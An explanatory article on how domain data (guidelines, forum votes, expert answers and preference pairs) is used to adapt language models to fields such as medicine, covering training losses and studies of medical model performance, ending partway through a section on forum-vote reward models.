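# Data sources for aligning language models to specialised domains

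## What domain data is and how a model learns from it

A domain is a field with its own vocabulary, facts and standards for a good answer, such as cardiology or contract law. A large language model predicts text one token at a time, each about three quarters of an English word. Developers first train it on a broad collection of writing to produce a general model that can write about almost any subject. Domain data is the data they then use to improve that model in one field. It may include guidelines and textbooks, forum threads with their votes, answers written by experts, or experts' judgements of which of two answers is better.

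### Where a general model falls short

General models struggle in specialised domains partly because they lack the relevant facts. Specialist knowledge makes up a small part of general text, and models are weak on topics that rarely appear in their training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this problem, cites a test in which open-source models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompt listed the relevant signs. Models also lack know-how that practitioners rarely write down, such as the order in which a clinician rules out possible diagnoses. *TechRAG* (2026), a paper on tyre mechanics and vehicle dynamics, points out that a model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and that its answers in such a specialised field tend to be generic or to conflict with assumptions that all engineers in the field share.

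Vocabulary causes a different kind of error, because fields reuse ordinary words. In a clinical note, "tears" may be ruptures in a muscle. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a general model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) with a version of it that other researchers had trained further on medical data. The general model picked the right definition of a medical term from five options 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a difference within the margin of error. When the models had to judge whether a word was jargon in its context, they scored 58.8% and 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. In 367 of the 368 cases that only the medical model got wrong, it had taken an ordinary word for jargon. The general model had missed a specialised meaning in 196 of the 197 cases that only it got wrong. This is one pair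 of small models, and larger ones may behave differently, but the results show that medical training data does not guarantee a better grasp of medical language.

A model may also have learned the wrong standard for a good answer. For example, it can have all the pharmacology it needs and still answer at once where a clinician would first ask a question. HealthBench, a test built with 262 physicians, grades models' responses in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models had doubled their average score on it within a year but remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. Newer models may do better.

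### Two senses of alignment

People who adapt models use "aligned" to mean two things. One is that the model's answers meet the field's own standards, so that a pharmacist, for example, would find the right warnings in the right order. The other is that the model keeps the general safety and honesty it had before adaptation, so that it still refuses to help plan an overdose and still indicates when an answer is uncertain. Research papers often use the same word for both. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), for example, describes preference tuning as aligning models to human judgements of "quality, helpfulness, or safety".

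It helps to distinguish answering domain questions well from refusing dangerous requests, because success at one is not evidence of success at the other. A thousand good answers about drug interactions may contain no example of a pharmacist refusing a dangerous request, in which case training on them does not directly teach the model to keep refusing such requests.

### One question in four records

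Suppose a patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A strong general model of 2026 would probably answer this well. It is a useful example because the question is short and the right answer depends on the circumstances.

Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class that can harm the kidneys and raise blood pressure. The extent of the harm depends on which tablets a patient takes. Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, followed 92,880 Japanese patients who had sudden kidney injury and compared each patient's time on a drug with their time off it. Injury was 3.3 times as frequent during NSAID use and 9.9 times as frequent during use of diuretics ("water tablets"). The riskiest pairing was a diuretic with an NSAID. Adding an ACE inhibitor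 or angiotensin receptor blocker (tablets whose names end in -pril or -sartan) did not measurably increase that risk.

The evidence suggests that the effect of anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen on blood pressure depends on which other tablets the patient takes. *Comparative effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) on blood pressure* found that NSAIDs raised it by 2 mmHg more than paracetamol on average, and by 6 mmHg more in patients on beta-blockers. *The effects of lumiracoxib 100 mg once daily vs. ibuprofen 600 mg* compared high-dose ibuprofen with lumiracoxib, another painkiller, and found the largest difference, about 8 mmHg, in patients on tablets with names ending in -pril or -sartan. So answering well requires finding out which other tablets the patient takes.

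Here is how the matter might appear in four kinds of record, all of them invented. A clinical guideline might give it one paragraph:

> In adults with hypertension, avoid systemic NSAIDs, including ibuprofen, where possible. Taking them with a diuretic increases the risk of acute kidney injury. If pain relief is needed, consider paracetamol or a topical NSAID.

In a table, the *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Jones, 2025) advises American clinicians to avoid systemic NSAIDs when possible and to consider topical ones. A language model can learn facts from such text, along with terms like "systemic" (taken into the whole body) and "topical" (put on the skin). But the text is written for clinicians and contains no patient or question, so it gives no example of how to reply to a worried person or what to ask them.

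Someone writes on a health forum, "On BP tablets and my back is killing me. Is ibuprofen ok?" Four replies follow, each with its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes).

| Reply | Net votes |
|---|---|
| Six years on ramipril and I take ibuprofen whenever my knee plays up. Never had a problem. | +41 |
| Which tablets? With a water pill it can hurt your kidneys. Ask a pharmacist before you take any. | +17 |
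| NSAIDs cut prostaglandin synthesis and hence renal perfusion. Look at your eGFR. | +3 |
| Bin the tablets and drink beetroot juice. | −8 |

The thread preserves patients' own phrasing of the question and records which replies readers liked. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes like these into about 15 million training examples by drawing two replies at random from a thread and treating the one with more net votes as preferred. The four replies above would yield six such pairs, two of which would rank a cheerful anecdote above a sounder reply. The anecdote may be true of the person who wrote it, and the votes don't show who cast them or whether the voters knew any medicine.

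A pharmacist, asked the same thing, might write:

> I'd hold off on ibuprofen until we know which tablets you take. It can raise blood pressure, and with a water tablet it can damage the kidneys. Paracetamol is usually the better choice for a few days of back pain, and ibuprofen gel is less likely to interfere with your medication than ibuprofen tablets are. What name is on the box, and have you ever had kidney or heart trouble?

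Unlike the guideline, this record contains a reply in plain words, with questions before advice. It doesn't show the range of other acceptable replies. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* tells patients on blood-pressure medicines to speak to their doctor before starting any type of ibuprofen. Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, from New Zealand, adds that beta-blockers and calcium channel blockers may carry less risk to the kidneys, but still urges great caution. In a training dialogue from HEARTe, an online course on heart care, a customer on amlodipine and ramipril asks for ibuprofen, and the pharmacist simply refuses and suggests paracetamol. A model that learns to imitate one of these answers can't distinguish its essential features from one professional's habits, and it has no example of a bad answer.

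The last record is a preference pair, which is two responses to one request with a label marking the better one. Response A reads, "That depends on your tablets. With a diuretic, ibuprofen can injure the kidneys. Which ones do you take?" Response B reads, "Yes, ibuprofen is fine with most blood-pressure medicines. Take 400 mg up to three times a day with food." The pharmacist prefers A and writes a short rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading any response to this question.

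| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks which blood-pressure tablets the patient takes | +5 |
| Warns of kidney injury with diuretics | +4 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol | +2 |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen before checking | −6 |

B is fluent and confident, and a model that had learned only from good answers might well produce it. The pair labels B as worse but doesn't explain why, so from the label alone a model could learn to prefer shorter answers, or answers that end in a question. The rubric narrows down the possible reasons. It also takes points off A, which scores 9 out of 11 because it offers the patient nothing for the pain. But a rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and this one would give full marks to a reply that asked the right questions and gave the right warnings but suggested a dangerous dose of paracetamol.

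### Learning from plain text

Each kind of record enters training at a particular stage, through a formula called a loss. The loss measures how far the model is from fitting the data, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce it.

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the process unusually fully for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest went through 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The only task is to predict the next token:

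$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

$\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters, $T$ for the number of tokens in the text, and $w_t$ for the token at position $t$. $p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ is the probability the model assigned to that token given the ones before it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. For example, the guideline contains the words "acute kidney injury". If the model assigns "kidney" a probability of 0.5 after "acute", that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If it assigns 0.01, the token adds 4.61. This stage produces a base model.

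Continued pretraining applies the same formula to new text, usually unlabelled documents from one domain. The guideline paragraph would be used at this stage. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, distinguishes continued pretraining from midtraining, a similar stage that a developer plans as part of a model's original training. Continued pretraining more often starts from a finished model that another organisation made. The boundary is unclear, and authors use both terms loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining partly by size, as a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows. *K2-Horizon* fits this description, with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text in its midtraining stage.

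The next-token loss measures only how well the model predicts the text it is training on, so training on new data can weaken abilities or behaviour the model learned earlier. Researchers call this forgetting. Wolfe describes the usual pattern, in which a model trained for longer may keep improving in the domain while getting worse on general tests.

The common remedy is replay, mixing general data into the domain training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews published recipes and shows that developers of general models do this routinely. For the Phi-4 models, Microsoft combined 75 billion tokens of new long documents with 175 billion "recall" tokens from earlier stages. The makers of Zamba-v1 used 60% earlier pretraining data and 40% new high-quality data.

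### Learning from good answers

A base model continues text, which is different from answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model that had to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name and then ran on through state governors, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this with instruction data, pairs of a request and a good response. The loss is the one used in pretraining, except that it counts only the response:

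$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The model takes the patient's question as input, but the question's tokens add nothing to the loss. Lambert calls this prompt masking. It trains the model to write what the pharmacist wrote, not to imitate patients.

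The amount of data used varies enormously. Lambert reports that 10,000 human-written examples were enough for a leading result soon after ChatGPT appeared, and that about a million requests now make a very good starting point for later stages. *K2-Horizon* used 330 billion tokens at this stage for its largest model, in a programme meant to cover many skills at once. Developers also set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) 10 to 100 times lower at this stage than in pretraining, partly to preserve what the model has already learned.

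### Learning from comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a limit of imitation with the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it should not assert it in half its answers. Developers have to select the behaviour they want from everything the model could produce. Comparisons let them do this with relatively little effort, since people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write a good one.

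The classic method first trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model of contests, which gives each competitor a positive strength and sets the chance that one beats another at its share of their combined strength. If each strength is $e$ raised to the power of a score, the chance depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the loss for one preference pair is:

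$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The preferred response is $y^+$, the rejected one is $y^-$, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\phi$ gives to response $y$ to request $x$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the pharmacist prefers response A to response B, and the reward model scores A at 2.5 and B at 1.5. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted chance that the pharmacist prefers A is $\sigma(1.0)$, or about 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the scores were equal, the predicted chance would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the scores harder towards the right order.

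Only the gap between two answers' scores counts, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A reward model trained this way ranks answers, but it has no fixed score above which an answer is safe. In a field like medicine, the higher-ranked of two answers may therefore still be dangerous.

In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. In some fields, a program can check the result directly, for instance by running code or verifying a calculation, so no reward model is needed.

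Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward, one can write down the language model that strikes the best balance between high scores and staying close to the start. Turned round, that equation gives the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the request. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, so when one score is subtracted from the other, that term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

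$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen reference copy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching the gap of 1.0 from the earlier example means making A about 22,000 times more likely relative to B than it was at the start, or about 5% per token if the change is spread over a 200-token answer. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change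 in relative probability produces the same gap.

Karouzos and colleagues describe how methods differ in the form of data they accept. Supervised fine-tuning needs requests paired with responses worth copying. Reward models and DPO need pairs of responses in which one is preferred over the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation takes single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, a format closer to feedback from a thumbs-up button. The order of the training stages also varies. For its largest model, the *K2-Horizon* team first ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, then merged the results into one model, and finally used supervised fine-tuning to repair the remaining weaknesses.

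### What to ask of a source

A developer choosing among the four ibuprofen records would want to know what a model would learn from each, since facts, manner and judgement come from different sources. The records also differ in reliability, because a guideline has been reviewed and an anecdote with forty-one votes has not. Their cost includes the right to use the material as well as the price of an expert's time. Each of the four losses measures only performance on the training data, so the developer also has to ask how training on a record affects the rest of the model's behaviour, including its safety and honesty on questions unrelated to ibuprofen.

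## Unlabelled text from the field: what it adds and when it fails to help

Documents like the ibuprofen guideline are usually the easiest domain data to gather in bulk, because research papers, court judgments, company filings and equipment manuals already exist and nobody has to label them. Continued pretraining on such text is usually called domain-adaptive pretraining, a name that comes from *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2020 paper showed gains from training on a field's text, and further gains from also training on text from the task itself.

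Much of the early evidence came from models that label text instead of writing it. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) lists some successes, such as medical versions of these models that were better at picking out medical concepts in patient reports and linking genes to diseases. Researchers had fine-tuned these models on labelled examples of the task after the domain training. People now expect a model to answer questions without this fine-tuning, which is a harder test of what it learned from the documents.

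### From documents to a trained model

The obvious source of text for a field may have the wrong style. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, consists largely of abstracts, which do not read much like a patient's question or a doctor's explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore searched general web text for medical passages. They split the text into pieces of about 1,000 words and scored each piece by its similarity to the nearest examples in a set of medical questions and answers. They did this for three sets of questions and kept the top half of the pieces each time. This filter is loose, because far less than half of the general web is about medicine.

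Next, developers remove duplicates, because repeated passages waste training time and make the model more likely to memorise them. This step can fail without anyone noticing. Rahman and colleagues describe a pool of two million pieces, three selections of one million each, and a final corpus of three million pieces after removing duplicates. A pool of two million can't supply three million different pieces, so either at least a third of the corpus is repeats or the paper misstates the size of the pool.

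Developers also search the training text for the questions they plan to test with, since a model trained on those questions can score well from memory. Rahman and colleagues looked for exact copies and for shared runs of 20 words. They found no copies and 22 passages with a shared run, all of which they read and judged to be stock biomedical phrases. But a word-for-word search misses paraphrases and translations. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted models from Alibaba's Qwen family to German medicine. They couldn't rule out that the models had already been trained on the test questions in English, because Alibaba does not disclose their training data.

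A low learning rate protects what the model already knows but slows learning, and there is no standard value. Rahman and colleagues used 0.00005 for a model with 100 million parameters. In *BioMamba*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a peak rate about thirty times lower for a model of similar size, and an even lower one for their largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters. They also adjusted the model's lower layers more cautiously than its upper ones, to limit forgetting.

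Training uses the next-token prediction described earlier. The amount of text ranges from about 520 million tokens, which Yue and colleagues went through three times, to the 9.5 billion in Doll and colleagues' German corpus. If the starting model has already learned to follow instructions, this training can weaken that behaviour, because plain documents contain no instructions. To counter this, Doll and colleagues merged the adapted model with the original after training by blending their parameters.

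Finally, developers check the result, ideally against the same model before the extra training. The usual first measure is perplexity, $e$ raised to the power of the average next-token loss on text held back from training. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers measure perplexity on domain text to see what the model gained and on general text to get some idea of what it lost.

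### Why a lower loss need not mean better answers

The next-token loss weights every token equally, but only a few tokens in a document carry its facts. Suppose a guideline passage has 50 tokens, and one of them, "kidney", names the organ at risk. If training raises the probability of that token from 0.01 to 0.5, the total loss on the passage falls by 3.9. If training instead makes each of the other 49 tokens 10% more probable, because the model has learned the phrasing of guidelines, the total falls by 4.7. The second model has the lower loss, even though it still gives "kidney" a probability of only 0.01.

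A model may also have learned a fact without being able to produce it on request. Training on the guideline teaches the model to write "kidney" after a particular run of clinical words. A patient's question about water tablets and a sore back contains few of those words, and this kind of training gives the model no practice in getting from one to the other. (Rewriting documents as questions and answers is one remedy, which a later section covers.)

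During domain training, the perplexity of Rahman and colleagues' model on held-back medical text fell from 27.3 to 13.6. Yet the finished model scored little better than chance on MedQA, a set of questions modelled on American licensing exams. It did much better on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, scoring within 2.9 percentage points of a medical model about 70 times its size. So it could use medical text it was given, but could not recall much medicine unaided. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to its size, since 100 million parameters leave little room for facts. A larger model would presumably show a smaller gap.

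Doll and colleagues followed the gap over time in larger models. They trained eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the German text and saved 18 versions of each during training. Every version answered multiple-choice exam questions and wrote free answers to medical requests, which another language model judged against the original model's answers. The judge's preference for the adapted models reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on the exam questions.

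That difference rests on only six models and could be chance (p = 0.06), but other measurements point the same way. When the judge scored qualities separately, the scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while the score for factual accuracy kept improving until the end of training. The mix of words in the answers, which the researchers measured without a judge, also settled early, after about 1.9 billion tokens. A developer who stopped at two billion tokens because the answers already read like a German doctor's might therefore miss later gains in factual accuracy. No clinician checked the answers, so the accuracy scores depend on the judge's own medical knowledge.

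### The medical comparisons of 2024 and 2025

By 2024 several groups had released medical versions of open models and reported that these beat general models. Jeong and colleagues tested seven of them, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, against the general model each was built from. Each pair differed only in the medical training, which mostly used PubMed articles. The tests were 13 sets of multiple-choice questions drawn from licensing exams, research abstracts and academic subjects such as anatomy.

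Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's score, so the researchers chose prompts for each model separately. They tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples, then tested the model with the one that did best on a separate set of questions. To account for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win only when the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 12.1% of cases, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

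Earlier papers had found gains partly because they lacked these precautions. When Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted every difference in accuracy as a win or a loss, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.4% to 70.5% on prompts without worked examples. Trivial changes in layout could produce such swings. On one test of clinical knowledge, the best prompt for the medical model Clinical-Camel put the word "Question" between asterisks, while the best prompt for its base model put three hash signs before the word.

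*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extends the study to ten medical models and to questions about real clinical notes. It also reviews how the developers of nine families of medical models, two of which handle images, tested them. The developers of six compared them with their base models, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

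The medical models did even worse on clinical notes, where they beat their base models in 26.7% of cases, tied in 16.7% and lost in 56.7%. These percentages come from only 30 comparisons (ten models on three sets of questions), but they provide no evidence that training on journal articles prepares a model for clinical notes. Notes are full of abbreviations and clipped or faulty grammar, and read very differently from published papers.

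The picture changed when the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on examples of the task before testing them.

| Test | Medical model better | Tied | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions, three examples in the prompt | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam-style questions, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
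| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

After fine-tuning, the medical models never did significantly worse on exam-style questions and usually did better, though by only 1.6 percentage points on average. This fits the older evidence from models that label text, where domain training also prepared models for fine-tuning. The result suggests the medical training had taught the models something that prompting alone did not bring out.

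Some of the losses before fine-tuning probably had little to do with medicine. In the 2024 study, a model scored nothing if its reply matched none of the listed options or picked several. When the researchers instead made every model choose among the answer letters, the medical models' share of losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while their share of wins barely moved, at 11.2%. The extra training had apparently made some models worse at giving an answer in the expected form. Correcting for that turned losses into ties but did not reveal an advantage in medical knowledge.

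### Tests on newer models

Those comparisons used base models from 2023 and 2024, mostly from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Doll and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with better but uneven results. In free answers, most adapted models did better than their originals. On a scale where 0.5 means no change, the Qwen2.5 models typically levelled off between 0.61 and 0.70, and the newer Qwen3 models between 0.53 and 0.64. The largest Qwen3 model finished slightly below its starting point.

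Fewer models improved on HealthBench, which grades responses against physicians' criteria. On 180 of its German conversations, only two of the eight models scored higher than their original versions. Those two also had the clearest gains on exam questions. This supports the view that style accounted for much of the judge model's preference. However, most of the conversations were machine-translated, so they imperfectly represent what German patients ask.

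An earlier study by the same group, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), used BioMistral as a point of comparison. BioMistral had been the only one of Jeong and colleagues' original seven to win more often than it lost both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Even the weakest general model in the study, before any adaptation, beat it on three of four German medical tests. BioMistral was at a disadvantage in German, since its medical training came from PubMed articles, which are mostly in English. Still, a medical model can beat its own base model and lose to the next general one, so a developer needs to make both comparisons.

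The largest model in these newer tests has 8 billion parameters, so the tests don't show how much the same training would improve one of the leading models of 2026.

### Where domain text does help

Domain text adds more when the general model performs less well on the field in its users' language. Doll and colleagues trained models on extra German medical text and compared each with the next larger general model in its family, which had no such training. Before adaptation, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.26 against the 14-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 would be parity. Afterwards it scored 0.46. That is a substantial gain for a hospital that has to run a model on its own modest hardware. Smaller models closed less of the gap. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 0.07 to 0.16 against the 7-billion-parameter model.

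German is well represented on the web, so it is a mild case. Doll and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models on Portuguese texts in law, medicine and accounting. The specialised models did better than general ones at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with size. However, the study measured perplexity on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how well the models would answer a Portuguese lawyer's questions. *Biomed-Enriched* (2025) provides some evidence from French. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several selections of biomedical text, and the selection that favoured French gave the best results on French medical exam questions.

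Careful selection can also make domain text more useful. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) selects text during training. At each step, it estimates how training on each passage in a candidate batch would change the model's predictions on a small reference set, then keeps half the batch. It samples passages at random, giving more weight to those that would help most and less to those that would teach the model the same thing as passages already chosen.

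One paper tested data selection on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using three billion tokens from SciencePedia, a collection of scientific text. After training on 0.5 billion selected tokens, the model had a higher average score on two science tests than a model trained on all three billion. So the other five-sixths of the text added nothing useful on balance, and may have done some harm. The paper doesn't establish whether the cause was repetition, poor text or too much training.

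The choice of reference set matters a great deal. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an older and smaller type of model from scratch on web text. Random selection gave an average score of 40.3 across ten tests. The method scored 41.0 with an ordinary reference set and 41.8 with one chosen to resemble the test questions, so about half of the larger improvement came from aiming at the tests. The method also beat random selection, by 40.1 to 38.1, on six tests that played no part in choosing the reference set, so aiming at the tests does not explain all of the improvement. A developer who knows what users will ask can reasonably choose a reference set that resembles those questions, but then needs to test on different ones.

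In *BioMamba*, Yue and colleagues improved five Mamba2 models on biomedical text with little or no loss of general ability. Mamba2 is a design that handles long texts with less computation than the usual one. They trained the models on a mixture of 80% PubMed abstracts, 10% general web text and 10% Wikipedia. Perplexity fell by 7 to 11% on PubMed text and changed by about 1% at most on web text. On six general tests of reading, common sense and school science, every score stayed within three percentage points of the original model's.

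The general text in the mixture is a form of replay, and a control run shows that it mattered. When Yue and colleagues trained a model with 370 million parameters on PubMed abstracts alone, its perplexity rose by 69% on Wikipedia text and by 15% on web text. The model even became slightly worse at predicting held-out PubMed abstracts, with perplexity rising from 9.3 to 9.9.

The gain in usable skill is less clear. By the same arithmetic as in the guideline example, a 10% fall in perplexity could come entirely from better prediction of phrasing. Yue and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the original and adapted models on the same tasks. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, the adapted models scored higher at every size, by 0.5 to 7 percentage points. On another set of biomedical questions, the smallest model gained 14.6 points, the largest gained nothing and one of the others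 lost 1.2. That set had only 82 questions, so each answer is worth 1.2 points.

The adapted models also wrote hospital discharge summaries that shared slightly more wording with the real ones. At the largest size, they contradicted the patient's admission record about as often as the original models did, in 7 to 9% of cases. Yue and colleagues found that loss on held-back text poorly predicted how well their fine-tuned models wrote clinical text, which is a further reason to test models on the task itself.

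### What separates the successes from the failures

The clearest difference between cases where unlabelled text helps and cases where it doesn't is whether the text is new to the model. Jeong and colleagues note that open collections commonly used to train general models often include PubMed, so a medical model trained on PubMed may largely be training on text its base model has already seen. Their fine-tuning results fit this explanation. The medical models built on Llama 3 won less often than most of those built on the older Llama 2, which would be expected if the newer general models had less left to learn from the same articles.

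By the same reasoning, domain text should help most when it has never been on the public web, as with a manufacturer's service manuals or a hospital's internal protocols. That is plausible, but these comparisons don't test it. All the training text that the medical models' makers disclosed came from public sources.

It also matters whether the text resembles the eventual task. Most of the medical models had trained on journal articles, and they did badly on clinical notes. Two exceptions were Clinical-Camel and Med42, whose training data included conversations and exam questions as well as articles. Without worked examples in the prompt, they beat their base model on 87.5% and 75% of the clinical-note tests, respectively.

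Some of that advantage probably came from skill at answering rather than knowledge of medicine, because their base model had not been trained to follow instructions. When the prompt included three worked examples showing both models the answer format, Clinical-Camel won none of its comparisons and lost two out of three, while Med42 still won two out of three. There were too few tests per model to determine how much of the benefit came from conversational data, but the results show why a fair comparison has to give the base model help with the format.

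Doll and colleagues doubt that continued pretraining alone is the best tool when exact facts matter most. They recommend combining it with retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. For the ibuprofen question, that would mean giving the model the guideline paragraph when it answers. Domain training could still be worthwhile in such a system, since Rahman and colleagues' small model did best when answering from a supplied passage.

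## Forum votes as a record of what people prefer

Forum votes show which of two answers a field's members prefer, information that documents from the field rarely contain. Developers don't need to have the answers annotated, because readers vote on them anyway. Much of the research uses Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to cookery. Readers there vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted.

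### From a thread to a preference pair

A developer can turn forum votes into preference data by pairing two answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as preferred. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues count the mark for an accepted answer as one extra upvote. Many threads yield no pairs because they have fewer than two answers. In the Stack Exchange data that Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed in *The Myopia of Crowds*, about 10% of questions had no answer and 42% had only one.

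It matters that the answers being compared respond to the same question, because a popular question attracts more votes for every answer to it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* when they compared well-received and poorly received answers to different mathematics questions. A simple classifier given only the question predicted how an answer had been received almost as well as one given only the answer.

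One pair in the *WorldPM* training data comes from a thread on whether every continuous function on the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. The preferred answer, with 16 votes, says that this fails in general and gives a short counterexample. The other, with 6 votes, opens with "Yes" and then gives the condition for an extension to exist. That condition is correct, so voters favoured the answer that directly addresses the question rather than separating true mathematics from false.

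Keeping only pairs of responses with a wide vote margin has no clear overall benefit, even though a one-vote lead could easily be luck. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on pairs with different margins. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, training on margins of one or two votes gave 79.9%, and training on wider margins gave 84 to 86%. On RM-Bench, a similar test, the narrowest margins gave the best result, 75.2%, compared with 71.1% for margins of 11 or more.

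A developer can also filter pairs of answers by posting time, since an older answer has had longer to collect votes. A mild filter keeps only pairs posted close together in time, while a stricter one keeps only pairs in which the later answer scored higher.

### Votes first, specific judgements afterwards

The idea of first training a reward model on votes goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Comparisons collected for a particular purpose are expensive, and they wanted a model to need fewer of them. They added a stage between ordinary pretraining and the final training on specific judgements, in which the model learned from large public records of preference: Stack Exchange, Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism.

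They then trained the model on small sets of comparisons about summaries, everyday situations and ethics. With only 500 or 5,000 comparisons, large models that had gone through the extra stage did markedly better than those that had not. The votes helped even when they didn't concern the final task, because they gave the model a general sense of what makes one text better than another, which a few specific comparisons could then adjust.

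### What 15 million pairs taught

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how far this could go with more data. They first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The table also includes a model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site, and ArmoRM, an existing open reward model. Figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the right response, so guessing would give 50.

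| Training data | RewardBench | Picking the correct answer | Agreeing with chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 83.3 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| ArmoRM, for comparison | 89.8 | 64.3 | 60.2 |

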